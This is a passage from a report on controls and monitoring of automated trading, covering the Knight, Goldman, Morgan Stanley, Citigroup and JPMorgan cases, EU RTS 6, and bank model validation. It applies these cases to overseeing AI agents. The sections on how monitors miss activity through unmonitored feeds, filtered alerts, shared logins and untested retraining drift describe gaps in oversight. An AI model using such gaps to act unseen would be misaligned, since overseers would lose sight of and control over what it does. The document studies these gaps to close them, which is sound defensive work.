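It is less true of the other 44 minutes. A manager with clear authority to disconnect the router, and instructions to do so before looking for the cause, could have saved Knight around $400 million by acting within five minutes. That is slow for trading software, but it would probably have kept Knight out of danger.

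People also had time to prevent the accident. The first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened. According to the SEC, a second technician's check could have averted the whole event, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. Checking that all eight servers have the same code is ordinary practice and takes minutes. Still, the decisive check is always easy to name afterwards, and a large firm skips many checks that turn out not to matter.

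Automatic limits can also fail when people are free to lift them. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned internal indications of interest into about 16,000 live options orders, all priced at $1. Goldman's circuit breakers cut off outgoing messages when there were too many, but the SEC (2015) found that an employee then lifted them. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), he worked in a monitoring unit called Mission Control and believed he had the authority to do so because no one objected.

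ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) explains that nobody had told Mission Control that Goldman had switched to a new system the day before, so a burst of messages may well have looked like a nuisance rather than a fault. Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million but lost about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. According to ThinkAdvisor, the employee should have had authorisation from the options traders, so even the proper procedure would have left the decision with the first line.

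Morgan Stanley's case involved no software fault. In October 2012 a trader at Rochdale Securities, a Morgan Stanley customer, bought about $525 million of Apple shares through the bank's electronic trading desk. Rochdale's limit was $200 million a day. According to the SEC (2014), the desk raised it to $500 million and later to $750 million without properly checking whether the increases were justified. The trader had changed a customer's order for 1,625 shares to 1,625,000, hoping to keep any profit and to claim the larger order was a mistake if the price fell. Rochdale lost $5.3 million and went out of business.

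In all three cases, people made the most important decisions slowly or neglected to make them, even though the software ran at machine speed. A system like Knight's needs an automatic limit, but that limit is only as good as the number it is set to and the rules for changing that number.

### What remains for the second line

**Choosing the limits** is the most obvious task, and the first line has little incentive to do it well. A tight limit blocks legitimate orders, which annoys traders and customers every week, while its benefit may not appear for years. The SEC found in *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) that Merrill had a limit of 5 million shares an order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so the limit equalled about 63 days of normal trading. Merrill cut some other limits from 25 million shares to 50,000 after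 the investigation began, which suggests the business had never needed the higher figure.

A limit's placement matters as much as its size. A firm as active as Knight needs a large company-wide limit, or it will keep blocking its own business. An account for stray trades should normally be almost empty, so a small limit there would rarely block legitimate trades and would reveal a fault early. To find such places, the second line needs to know much more about how the systems fit together than Knight's inventory showed.

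Testers can use invented harmful actions to check limits as well as monitors. In a remark published with the Knight order (SEC, 2013), Daniel Hawke of the SEC said that brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, recommends checking that hard blocks trigger and suggests testing difficult cases, such as a large order in a thinly traded share. This work does not have to keep pace with live trading, so an independent team can do it thoroughly.

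The second line can also approve changes to the limits. The limits handle millions of orders and leave only a few requests for exceptions, so a person can consider each one much as a credit officer considers a loan. The orders in the Morgan Stanley case came in steadily over a whole day, which left time to ask Rochdale's management whether it really wanted half a billion dollars of Apple shares. FINRA advises firms to approve and document temporary increases, and to make sure the limit returns to its old value. Some firms also use soft blocks, which hold an order until a member of staff releases it. FINRA wants a written reason for each release and a separate review of those reasons. The method fails if exceptions become routine, because a reviewer who gets 500 requests a day can't consider each one carefully.

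The power to stop trading is the hardest to assign, because whoever holds it will rarely be sure that anything is wrong. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs $1 million in lost business, and finding the cause before halting would take five more minutes. At Knight's rate of loss, a real fault would cost $51 million in those five minutes. Stopping at once is then the better choice whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 2%. A trading desk tends to demand much stronger evidence, because halting also stops its own revenue. This is a reason to give the second line a stop control that it can use without anyone else's consent.

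But independence alone would not be enough. Mission Control had its own view of Goldman's trading and could in practice intervene, and it used that ability to let more bad orders out. A second-line officer with a stop control needs to know what the technology staff changed the night before and to have a rule for when to act that doesn't depend on finding the cause.

### Enforcement from 2013 to 2026

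Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Morgan Stanley paid $4 million in 2014, Goldman $7 million in 2015 and Merrill $12.5 million in 2016, then the highest penalty under the rule. Latour Trading paid $5 million and Wedbush $2.44 million, bringing the total for the six cases to about $43 million. Knight lost that much in a little over four minutes, so a large broker stands to lose more from such an accident than from a penalty.

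The Goldman order also included a finding unrelated to the options incident. More than two years after the rule took effect, the firm calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to shut off orders if it went over the limit. A firm losing money at Knight's rate would lose about $300 million in 30 minutes.

Cases have continued, though the recent ones are mostly smaller and brought by exchanges. Cboe, which runs several exchanges, lists settlements with Global Execution Brokers in March 2026 and UBS Securities in August 2026 that cite the rule. The common failings FINRA listed in December 2025 would have been familiar in 2012. They include unreasonable thresholds, limits that staff change during the day without approval, and yearly reviews that don't record which systems were examined. These cases cannot show how many accidents the rule has prevented, because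 there is nothing to prosecute when a limit works.

A 2026 settlement between the exchange Nasdaq Texas and TD Securities (USA) shows how long a known weakness can last. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the failings began in November 2021 at Cowen, a broker that later merged into TD Securities, and continued until April 2026. The firm had set its control for catching orders too large for the market in a share at 500% of the share's average daily volume, and later reduced it to 30%. It also had no system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks.

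Cowen had already settled with four regulators over the same two problems in September 2023, and had told them that it had fixed the problems or was doing so. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that it had not fixed them. The fine was $85,000. Anyone at the firm authorized to send an oversized order through a test copy of the system could have discovered that the volume limit was still too high.

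## Europe's rule for independent live monitoring, and Citigroup's 2022 trading error

The American market access rule depends on limits that block an order before it reaches an exchange. The European Union requires such limits too, but it also requires someone other than the trader to watch the software while it trades. This requirement is in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which the industry calls RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standard"). The regulation covers investment firms whose software decides things like the timing, price or size of an order. The UK kept it after leaving the EU and has since amended it.

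RTS 6 is aimed directly at the task risk functions find hardest, which is overseeing continuous decisions as they happen. Citigroup's London broker had a team for this when one of the broker's traders mistyped an order in May 2022.

### Who watches, and who can stop the trading

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function must both monitor the firm's algorithmic trading in real time for as long as the firm sends orders. The risk function can be the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function set up for the purpose. Both the EU's original text, *Article 16 Real-time monitoring*, and the current British one, in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017) from the UK's market conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), include this requirement.

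The monitors count as independent if they are "not hierarchically dependent on the trader" and can challenge the trader when necessary. An outside company can do the monitoring. This test of independence is weaker than the usual one for a second line, whose staff do not report to the business at all. Read literally, it would allow monitors to report to the trader's own head of department.

The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the event. The people who receive it must respond "in a timely manner", with no fixed deadline, and the firm needs a process for acting as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Checks on the firm's overall exposure can be slower still. RTS 6 requires "continuous" assessment of market and credit risk, but *"Continuous" assessment and monitoring of market and credit risk* (2017), from the European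 Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, accepts checks during the day or at the end of it.

Article 12 requires the firm to have a stop control that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, but it does not say who should hold it. Under *Chapter I General Organisational Requirements*, compliance staff must either have direct access to the control or be in contact at all times with someone who does, so being able to phone that person could be enough. The live monitors must start remedial action where necessary, but RTS 6 does not guarantee them access to the stop control either.

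Compliance staff also need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work, and continuous contact with people who know them in detail. Firms must tell traders, compliance and risk management about any change to what the systems do, a notice that could have helped Goldman's Mission Control in 2013.

The firm must assess and validate its algorithms, governance and compliance with the rules once a year. The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff and tells compliance about any deficiencies. The firm's internal audit function, if it has one, then audits the report, and senior management approves it. The yearly tests include running the systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

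This division of work looks much like the three lines model applied to software. But if risk management also does the live monitoring, it reports on its own performance, and the audit is the first independent check on whether the monitoring works.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

Monday 2 May 2022 was a public holiday in the UK, though most European exchanges were open. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. A trader on the London desk wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was not working, so the trader typed the order straight into the desk's order system.

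The screen had one box for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

Before going on, the trader checked a third box, which normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was down that morning, so the system had no index price and used −1 instead. It multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked exactly like a $58 million sale. Other boxes on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

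A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the "soft" warnings with one click, and chose to override. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken about 24 minutes. The most useful line would have been the warning that the whole basket exceeded $100 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, reports in its *Final Notice* (2024) that this warning was at the bottom of the list. It gave no total because of the missing data.

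A last window asked the trader to confirm a basket of $196 billion, about 3,400 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK".

The problem went beyond one careless person. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a similar pop-up and missed a software fault as a result. That trader had explained that traders often received the pop-up because of problems with market data. People learn to dismiss a warning they see on many ordinary days, so the firm had in effect taught its traders to click through the human-in-the-loop control it had put on every basket.

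### What the limits, the trader and the monitors each did

The orders met several controls on their way to the market.

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
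| Trader cancelled while still live | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Exchanges had already executed | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, but the other $26 billion was still about 450 times what the trader meant to sell. Some of the 94% was also stopped by luck. The trading system rejected seven orders only because data was missing or the local exchange was closed for the holiday. The algorithm was also set to spread its sales over the rest of the day, which kept most of the basket off the exchanges during the first few minutes.

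The hard limits applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The dollar limit was some 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, about $166,000, although the desk presumably traded much larger baskets on other days. No hard limit applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a basket limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, which would have cancelled every order. London also had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. That limit would also have stopped the whole basket.

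Another control was meant to suspend trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The Electronic Execution desk, which normally handled external clients' orders, had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the accident. The control suspended eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the PRA concluded that the sales would have been significantly smaller under the old threshold.

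The $1.4 billion that Citigroup did sell was 24 times the intended amount. An index of continental European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first orders, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader who made and confirmed the mistake was also the first to find it, by chance. At 09:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The screen should have shown that the desk stood to gain from rising prices on $1.075 billion of shares. Instead it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, and growing. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. Without that check, $24.6 billion of orders would have stayed live.

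The monitoring staff did not stop any of the orders, although their systems produced alerts quickly. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46 the trading system generated 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and its display linked them to a single desk and trader. The team that normally watched this display was on leave that morning, and one of its posts had been unfilled for a year. It had handed over to the Electronic Execution desk six minutes before the error.

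That desk did not pass on the alerts, or those for the suspended orders. As share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, while clients called to ask the same question. The staff learned from a senior manager that the orders were Citigroup's own, but by then the trader had cancelled them.

Citigroup had set up another team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, in 2018 to meet the requirement for independent live monitoring. The team's software received selected alerts from each trading system, and that morning it filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, about 34 minutes after the first large-order alerts and 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

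### How much faster monitoring could have saved

The algorithm sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes, an average of about $100 million a minute. If an attentive monitor had seen the 284 alerts and taken two minutes to understand them and telephone the trader, and the trader had then needed the same three and a half minutes to cancel, selling would have stopped at about 09:02, after about $570 million. If the monitor had been able to stop the algorithm directly and had done so within a minute of the alerts, about $110 million would have been sold.

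These estimates assume a steady pace of selling, but the selling may well have been faster at the start. Most of the fall in share prices came within five minutes, when a monitor can do little, so the monitor who telephones would have saved Citigroup money without sparing other investors much. Only a hard limit could have kept the orders from reaching the market.

Both regulators describe the monitoring team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, as part of the first line. A firm can apparently meet the RTS 6 independence test with such a team, since the test concerns only the team's relationship to the trader. The regulators list failings in how the monitoring worked, but they do not list the team's position in the organisation as one of them.

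Moving the team to the second line would not by itself have changed the outcome, because its staff would still have seen the same eight alerts and emailed the same busy desk. They needed a better feed, someone who was certain to answer, and permission to halt the orders themselves. A second-line manager might have objected sooner to the filter or the vacancy, but the notices contain no evidence either way.

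An incident at Citigroup in May 2021 shows another kind of dependence. Technology staff had switched off some duplicate checks in the software that sends orders to exchanges, and a bug also disabled the control against repeated orders. Four months later the software sent about 600 orders a second for one client, more than a million in all. The exchange noticed before Citigroup, whose monitors received no alert because the disabled control would have generated it. A monitor that only relays other controls' reports fails when those controls fail, so an independent function also needs its own count of the orders leaving the firm.

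### What the second and third lines had already found

Citigroup's slower, independent reviews had done better than its live monitoring. In August 2020, 21 months before the trading error, internal auditors reported that nobody checked whether traders were right to override soft warnings in several systems, including the one the London desk used. They warned that erroneous orders might reach the market and disrupt it. In October 2020 the compliance function found a similar problem with the managers of the cash equities business.

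A year later the auditors reported that live monitoring existed in some areas but needed extending. A separate audit rated the second line's oversight of electronic trading "Considerable Improvements Needed". When the second-line risk team reviewed the business's thresholds in 2021, it did not always leave evidence that it had challenged the reasons for them. An outside reviewer later found that the list of mandatory controls left out some of the controls in the London desk's order system.

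The PRA had also told Citigroup in 2019, 2020 and 2021 that its controls fell short. Meanwhile, equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in an automatic quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases.

The PRA acknowledges that Citigroup corrected a significant majority of the problems that compliance and audit had raised during those four years, and that an outside consultant and internal audit had validated some of the work. But the case resembles those the Chartered IIA found among firms the FCA had fined, in which reviewers reported weaknesses long before anyone fixed them.

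The reviewers also seem to have missed the most important gap, which was that London had no basket limit. The PRA's detailed account of their reports does not mention it. An independent reviewer could have found it at any time in the previous nine years by comparing the London settings page with its US counterpart.

### The repairs and the fines

Citigroup changed its limits within eleven days. It cut the hard limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, extended the 95% volume limit to orders for the algorithms, and returned the price threshold to 5%. It also gave London a hard limit of $4 billion on each basket, the same as New York's.

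These changes would stop a repeat of the same error, but not necessarily a smaller version of it. If a trader meant to sell $500,000 of the same index and again typed the figure into the box for units, the basket would come to about $3.8 billion, which is under the new limit. Its orders would average $11 million, so many would probably pass the single-stock limits as well. Citigroup moved the market in 2022 by selling $1.4 billion, so a basket of this size could do the same, and the firm would still depend on the trader reading the soft warnings or on someone watching the trades.

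In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, £61.6 million in total. Both figures include a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA based its penalty on the relevant desks' revenue since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. That gives firms a strong incentive to check whether a control in one office is missing from another.

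### What regulators have found at other firms

Citigroup's controls might have been unusually weak. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms of various sizes that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade limits, and many enforced them on an internal server so that orders breaking a limit could not leave the firm. Governance and self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018.

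Compliance expertise varied much more. At some firms, compliance staff knew the technology very well and, before an algorithm went live, questioned developers about how it would behave. At others, weak technical knowledge limited their ability to challenge trading behaviour, and some poorly understood their firm's own controls. Some firms relied more on the risk function than on compliance to lead the RTS 6 work, and some left compliance training out of their self-assessments. At some firms, a few people had to investigate a large volume of market abuse alerts.

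The review gives no counts, so "some firms" might mean two of the ten or six. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations of progress from two of the firms. The review also has no section on live monitoring by an independent function, the control that failed completely at Citigroup. It is therefore good evidence that firms have limits in place and uneven compliance expertise, but it offers little evidence of how quickly anyone outside the trading desk would react.

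ESMA also focused on limits. After the May 2022 crash, it and national regulators examined controls at a sample of EU firms, according to The TRADE's *European regulators launch pre-trade algorithmic trading supervisory action*. Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but ESMA described practice as "often divergent and not always robust" in a briefing for supervisors that appears in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

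The non-binding briefing gives the second line a larger part in choosing the limits. The law firm CMS explains in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that trading, risk management, compliance and IT staff should set the limits together, and that firms should document how they arrived at them using quantitative data. The FCA's findings on expertise also matter here, because compliance staff who do not understand the controls will contribute little to setting the limits.

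ESMA also says that if software chose an order's price, timing or quantity, the trading is algorithmic even when a person approves each order. Some firms might otherwise use that approval to argue that the rules don't apply to them. The Citigroup basket supports ESMA's position, since a trader approved it at three successive screens.

### Where AI comes in

ESMA (2026) briefly discusses AI, which the FCA's review does not. It says that firms now make extended use of AI in algorithmic trading, and that its briefing should help supervisors assess the new risks. Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI specifically, so ESMA applies the existing duties. Supervisors should look at how a firm deals with AI in its yearly validation, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. Otherwise its compliance staff could hardly have the general understanding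 that RTS 6 requires.

Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA suggests that they consider retesting when they retrain a machine learning component. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm retrains an algorithm every week, each retraining makes its average order 2% larger, and the firm retests only when a single update changes behaviour by more than 10%. No update triggers a test, yet after a year the average order is 2.8 times its original size (1.02⁵²). The risk function can catch this if it compares each new version with the last one it validated, instead of with the previous week's.

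## JPMorgan's gaps in trade surveillance

Live monitoring of trading algorithms mainly guards against accidents. Banks must also look for market abuse by their own traders and by clients who trade through them. They call this trade surveillance, and do most of it after the trading is over. Compliance departments usually run it, so it is one of the few monitors of continuous decisions that the second line operates itself. JPMorgan, the largest US bank, ran a surveillance system for about seven years before noticing that billions of order messages had never reached the system.

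### From an order to a report

Spoofing is a form of market abuse in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders they mean to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to sell ten futures contracts. The highest bid is 100.00, the lowest asking price is 100.01, and each 0.01 is worth $10 a contract. The trader offers the ten contracts at 100.01 and then places orders to buy 300 at 99.99. Other traders see what looks like strong demand, expect the price to rise, and buy the ten at 100.01. A second later the trader cancels the orders for 300. The trader makes $100 more than by selling at 100.00, and software can repeat this hundreds of times a day.

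To detect this, a surveillance system needs a record of every new order, change, cancellation and trade, and of who was behind each one. A record of trades alone would show an ordinary sale of ten contracts, because the other 300 never traded.

The system then runs pattern tests, which the industry calls scenarios. A simple one might flag any trader who has orders on both sides of the market, one at least ten times the size of the other, and who cancels the large order within two seconds of the small one trading. An analyst reviews each alert against market activity at the time, and either closes it or passes it to an investigator. The investigator reads the trader's messages, listens to recorded calls and asks for an explanation. If the trading still looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the authorities.

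| Step | Usual timing |
|---|---|
| Collecting orders and trades | Live, or in a file after the market closes |
| Running the pattern tests | Overnight, or within minutes at some firms |
| Analyst's review of an alert | The next day, or several days later |
| Investigation | Weeks or months |
| Report to the authorities | In the US, generally within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts; in the EU and UK, without delay once the suspicion is reasonable |

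None of these steps blocks an order. By the time the analyst opens the alert, the trader has sold the ten contracts and the buyer has slightly overpaid. A hard limit on order size would not have helped, since 300 contracts may be a normal order. Surveillance can only stop the trader from continuing and perhaps discourage others.

### Why one order proves little

Under American law, an order is spoofing only if the trader meant to cancel it before anyone could trade with it. But honest traders often cancel orders too. Market makers, who quote prices to buy and sell all day, cancel most of theirs because they have to update their quotes whenever the price moves. A single cancelled order looks the same in the data whatever the reason for it.

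A repeated pattern is better evidence of spoofing than a single match. If one trader in 1,000 is a spoofer, and the suspicious pattern accompanies 80% of a spoofer's small trades and, by coincidence, 5% of an honest trader's, then after one match the chance that the trader is a spoofer is only about 1.6%. After three matches in three trades, it is about 80%. This calculation assumes that the coincidences are independent, which they may not be, since an honest strategy could produce the same pattern every day. The analyst therefore still needs to know what the trader was trying to do or, if an algorithm placed the orders, what its designers wanted it to do.

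Some surveillance delay is therefore unavoidable, because the evidence builds up over time. For the same reason, missing data does damage out of proportion to the number of records lost. If two of the three matches never reach the system, the analyst sees one weak alert and will probably close it.

### What never reached the system

Three American regulators took action against JPMorgan in 2024: the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets. The fullest account is in the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024). JPMorgan admitted the order's facts about the size and causes of the gaps, but neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

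The gaps affected at least 30 exchanges and other electronic trading platforms around the world. Some dated back to 2014 or earlier. Most of the unmonitored activity was on one US futures exchange, which the CFTC does not name, and on certain foreign exchanges open to American customers. On the US exchange, JPMorgan failed to monitor billions of order messages between 2014 and 2021, more than 99% of the total.

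According to JPMorgan, these messages came largely from three algorithmic trading firms with "sponsored access", which lets a client send orders to an exchange using the bank's membership, usually without going through the bank's trading systems. The bank may therefore depend on the exchange for a record of what its client did. The exchange had its own duty to look for abuse, so it probably monitored the orders to some extent, but an exchange doesn't normally see what the same client is doing elsewhere.

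The effect on detection is easy to calculate:

share of abuse detected = share of activity that reaches the monitor × share of abuse the monitor catches in what it receives.

If 1% of trading activity reaches the surveillance system and the pattern tests catch 80% of the abuse in that activity, the bank detects 0.8% of all abuse, assuming abuse is spread evenly. Improving the tests to catch 95% would raise the overall rate to 0.95%, while repairing the feed so that all activity arrives would raise it to 80% with the existing tests.

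In September 2020, JPMorgan paid $920 million to settle charges of spoofing and manipulation in metals and US Treasury markets. It told the CFTC at the time that its systems now covered more than 40 futures and options exchanges and that it was refining its spoofing alerts. It says it did not know about the gaps then. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, Johnson (2024), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that these enhancements had failed. The alerts may have worked well on the messages they received, but the number of exchanges covered was a poor measure because an exchange could count as covered while almost none of its messages arrived.

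### Why nobody noticed for seven years

JPMorgan began using an outside supplier's surveillance system for futures in about 2014. The bank did not configure some of the data feeds properly, so some of the records that exchanges supplied never entered the system. Johnson stressed that a firm remains responsible for its surveillance even when it relies on a supplier's software.

Every quarter, the bank compared some of the order and trade data in its surveillance systems with other records to check that the data was complete. But it left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges. The CFTC says staff wrongly assumed that this data came from a "golden source" and needed no testing. The bank lost the data after the exchange had produced it, so even excellent exchange records could not have prevented the gap. Including these feeds in the quarterly check would probably have exposed the gap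 within three months of its start.

A gap like this also inconveniences no one. Analysts who receive 1% of the messages get far fewer alerts, and most of the missing alerts would have been false anyway. The lack of alerts looks like a lack of misconduct. Traders and clients have no reason to complain, as they do when a limit blocks a legitimate order. JPMorgan found the problem only in June 2021, while connecting a new exchange. It then reviewed its surveillance worldwide, told the CFTC about the gaps that year, and says it had closed them all by 2023.

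### Penalties, repairs and the question of misconduct

In March 2024, the OCC fined JPMorgan $250 million and the Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined it about $98.2 million. In May, the CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty but credited $100 million of what the bank had paid the other two regulators. The total was about $448 million, more than ten times the combined penalties in the six market access cases from Knight to Merrill. Knight paid $12 million for an accident that disrupted trading in dozens of stocks, whereas neither the CFTC nor the OCC identified a loss to anyone in JPMorgan's case.

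The CFTC did not determine whether the missing data contained misconduct. It gave JPMorgan 120 days to finish reviewing the trading and to report any misconduct related to the gaps. The OCC ordered a similar review. JPMorgan had said in a February 2024 filing, quoted by Banking Dive, that its own review was almost finished and had found no misconduct by employees and no harm to clients or the market.

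This is some reassurance, but it is the bank's own assessment. Most of the missing messages on the US exchange came from clients, so finding no employee misconduct doesn't rule out misconduct by clients. The claim about harm to the market is more relevant, but a bank is less able to investigate a client's intentions than an employee's because it can't read the client's internal communications.

The regulators required JPMorgan to do much more than reconnect the feeds. Under the OCC's *Consent Order*, the bank could not start trading on a new venue without the agency's agreement. It had to keep a complete list of its venues, assess each for the risk of misconduct, and keep a controlled record of how it had configured their data. Before changing a system, the bank had to consider the effects on other systems that supplied or relied on it. It also had to compare order and trade data automatically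 where possible, and give the second line effective oversight of the venues and the data.

The OCC assigned some of the checking to people outside the second line. It required an assessor from outside the bank, and told internal audit to improve its coverage of surveillance and confirm that most of the repairs had taken place. The CFTC separately required an independent consultant, whose review had to cover the list of venues, the completeness of the data and the settings of the pattern tests.

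Two of the three orders have ended. The Federal Reserve lifted its order in December 2025 (Price, 2025, *Fed Terminates 3 Actions Against Credit Suisse, JPMorgan*). Banking Dive saw no sign of this in April 2026 and seems to have missed the announcement. The OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026 and did not elaborate on its reasons, according to *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

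The OCC (2026) says it ends an order when the bank has complied with all of it, when the remaining parts are out of date, or when it moves those parts into a new order. The end of JPMorgan's order is therefore a good sign, but not proof that the bank made every repair. The CFTC's requirements continue until its enforcement staff accept a certificate of completion from the bank, and the CFTC has apparently not announced that they have accepted one.

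### Counting what the monitor should have received

JPMorgan's pattern tests could have been perfect and still missed almost everything on that exchange, and testing them more thoroughly might not have revealed this. The test suggested earlier for AT&T-style systems runs 100 invented harmful actions through a copy of a monitor. It puts the cases straight into the monitor and bypasses the feed, so the monitor would still pass.

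The remedy is reconciliation, which means comparing the monitor's records with an independent count of everything that happened. AT&T's auditors did something similar when they compared dollars billed with the invoices received. For the bank's imaginary AI agent, one day's comparison might look like this:

| Type of action | Recorded by the system that carried it out | Received by the monitor | Missing |
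|---|---|---|---|
| Fee refunds | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Changes to customers' details | 19,000 | 19,000 | 0 |
| Releases of held payments | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **50,000** | **49,000** | **1,000** |

The monitor has received 98% of the actions but none of the payment releases, where a mistake could send money to a thief. If the bank accepts differences of up to 3% to allow for late records, comparing totals raises no alarm. The bank needs to reconcile each type of action separately, and to match individual records as well as totals, because 500 missing records and 500 duplicates would cancel out.

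The independent count has to come from the system where the action takes effect, such as the payments ledger. The agent's own log is a poor substitute because a fault in the agent could affect both the action and the log entry. A copy of the monitor's feed would be missing the same records as the monitor. At JPMorgan, the count could have come from clearing, the process that settles trades after they happen. Clearing records would probably have shown three very active clients whose orders were almost entirely absent from the surveillance system.

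A software agent also needs its own login for each system it uses. If it shares one with 40 staff, the ledger can show how many payments the group released but not how many the agent released.

Reconciliation misses activity in any system left off the list of systems to reconcile, so the OCC wanted a complete list of venues as well as a comparison of the data. A bank can check that list against evidence that other departments keep for their own purposes, such as exchange memberships and invoices for trading fees. For an AI agent, the equivalents are the logins and permissions that the IT department has issued and the bills from outside services the agent uses.

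A bank can test the whole route simply by performing a harmless, labelled action in each system every day and confirming that it appears in the monitor. On a live exchange, where it can't practise spoofing, the bank can place one small genuine order and look for it the next morning.

An independent function is better suited to a daily comparison of records than to live monitoring. JPMorgan's problem involved billions of messages, but a daily comparison across 30 venues produces only 30 results. Software can match the records, and people can investigate the differences. The second line needs read-only access to both sets of records. It also needs the authority to have a broken feed repaired and to suspend the unmonitored activity if the repair takes too long.

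## Bank model validation from SR 11-7 to its 2026 replacement

A daily comparison of records can show that a monitor received every action, but not that the decisions behind those actions were good. Banks have long used validation to judge decisions made by models without reading each case. People who did not build the model, usually in the second line, test it before the bank relies on it and at intervals afterwards. They can spend weeks on one model that makes thousands of decisions an hour.

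For fifteen years, American banks organised validation around *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued jointly. Bankers know it by the Federal Reserve's reference number, SR 11-7. A shorter document, SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

### What SR 11-7 covered

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include expert opinion as long as the output was a number. This definition covered credit scores, formulas for pricing derivatives and many spreadsheets. The FDIC (2005), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had already pointed out that a spreadsheet for estimating loan losses may not look like a model, but its results go directly into a bank's accounts.

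The guidance distinguished damage caused by a mistake in a model from damage caused by using a sound model for something it was not built for. Such misuse is easy to overlook in an automated system because the software keeps producing estimates for whatever cases arrive.

SR 11-7 also called for effective challenge, which requires validators to have technical knowledge, influence, and incentives to find fault. Those incentives are stronger when validators are separate from the developers and when their pay reflects the quality of their reviews. The agencies wanted to see cases in which a validator's findings had led a bank to change a model or stop using it, because they did not treat separate reporting lines as proof of independence.

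Influence may be the hardest of these to obtain. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an article on Risk.net, reports that some senior model risk executives wonder whether their boards really care about model risk, and several admit they would not dare ask openly.

### The three parts of validation

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates the probability of fraud for each of its 50,000 daily payments, and blocks any payment above 60%. SR 11-7 divided the validator's work into three parts.

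The first task was to judge whether the model is conceptually sound. The validator reads the developers' documents, questions their choice of data and compares their method with alternatives. The validator also changes the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. If a payment of £99 scores 2% and an otherwise identical payment of £101 scores 70%, the model is probably unstable. Extreme inputs help show where the model stops working.

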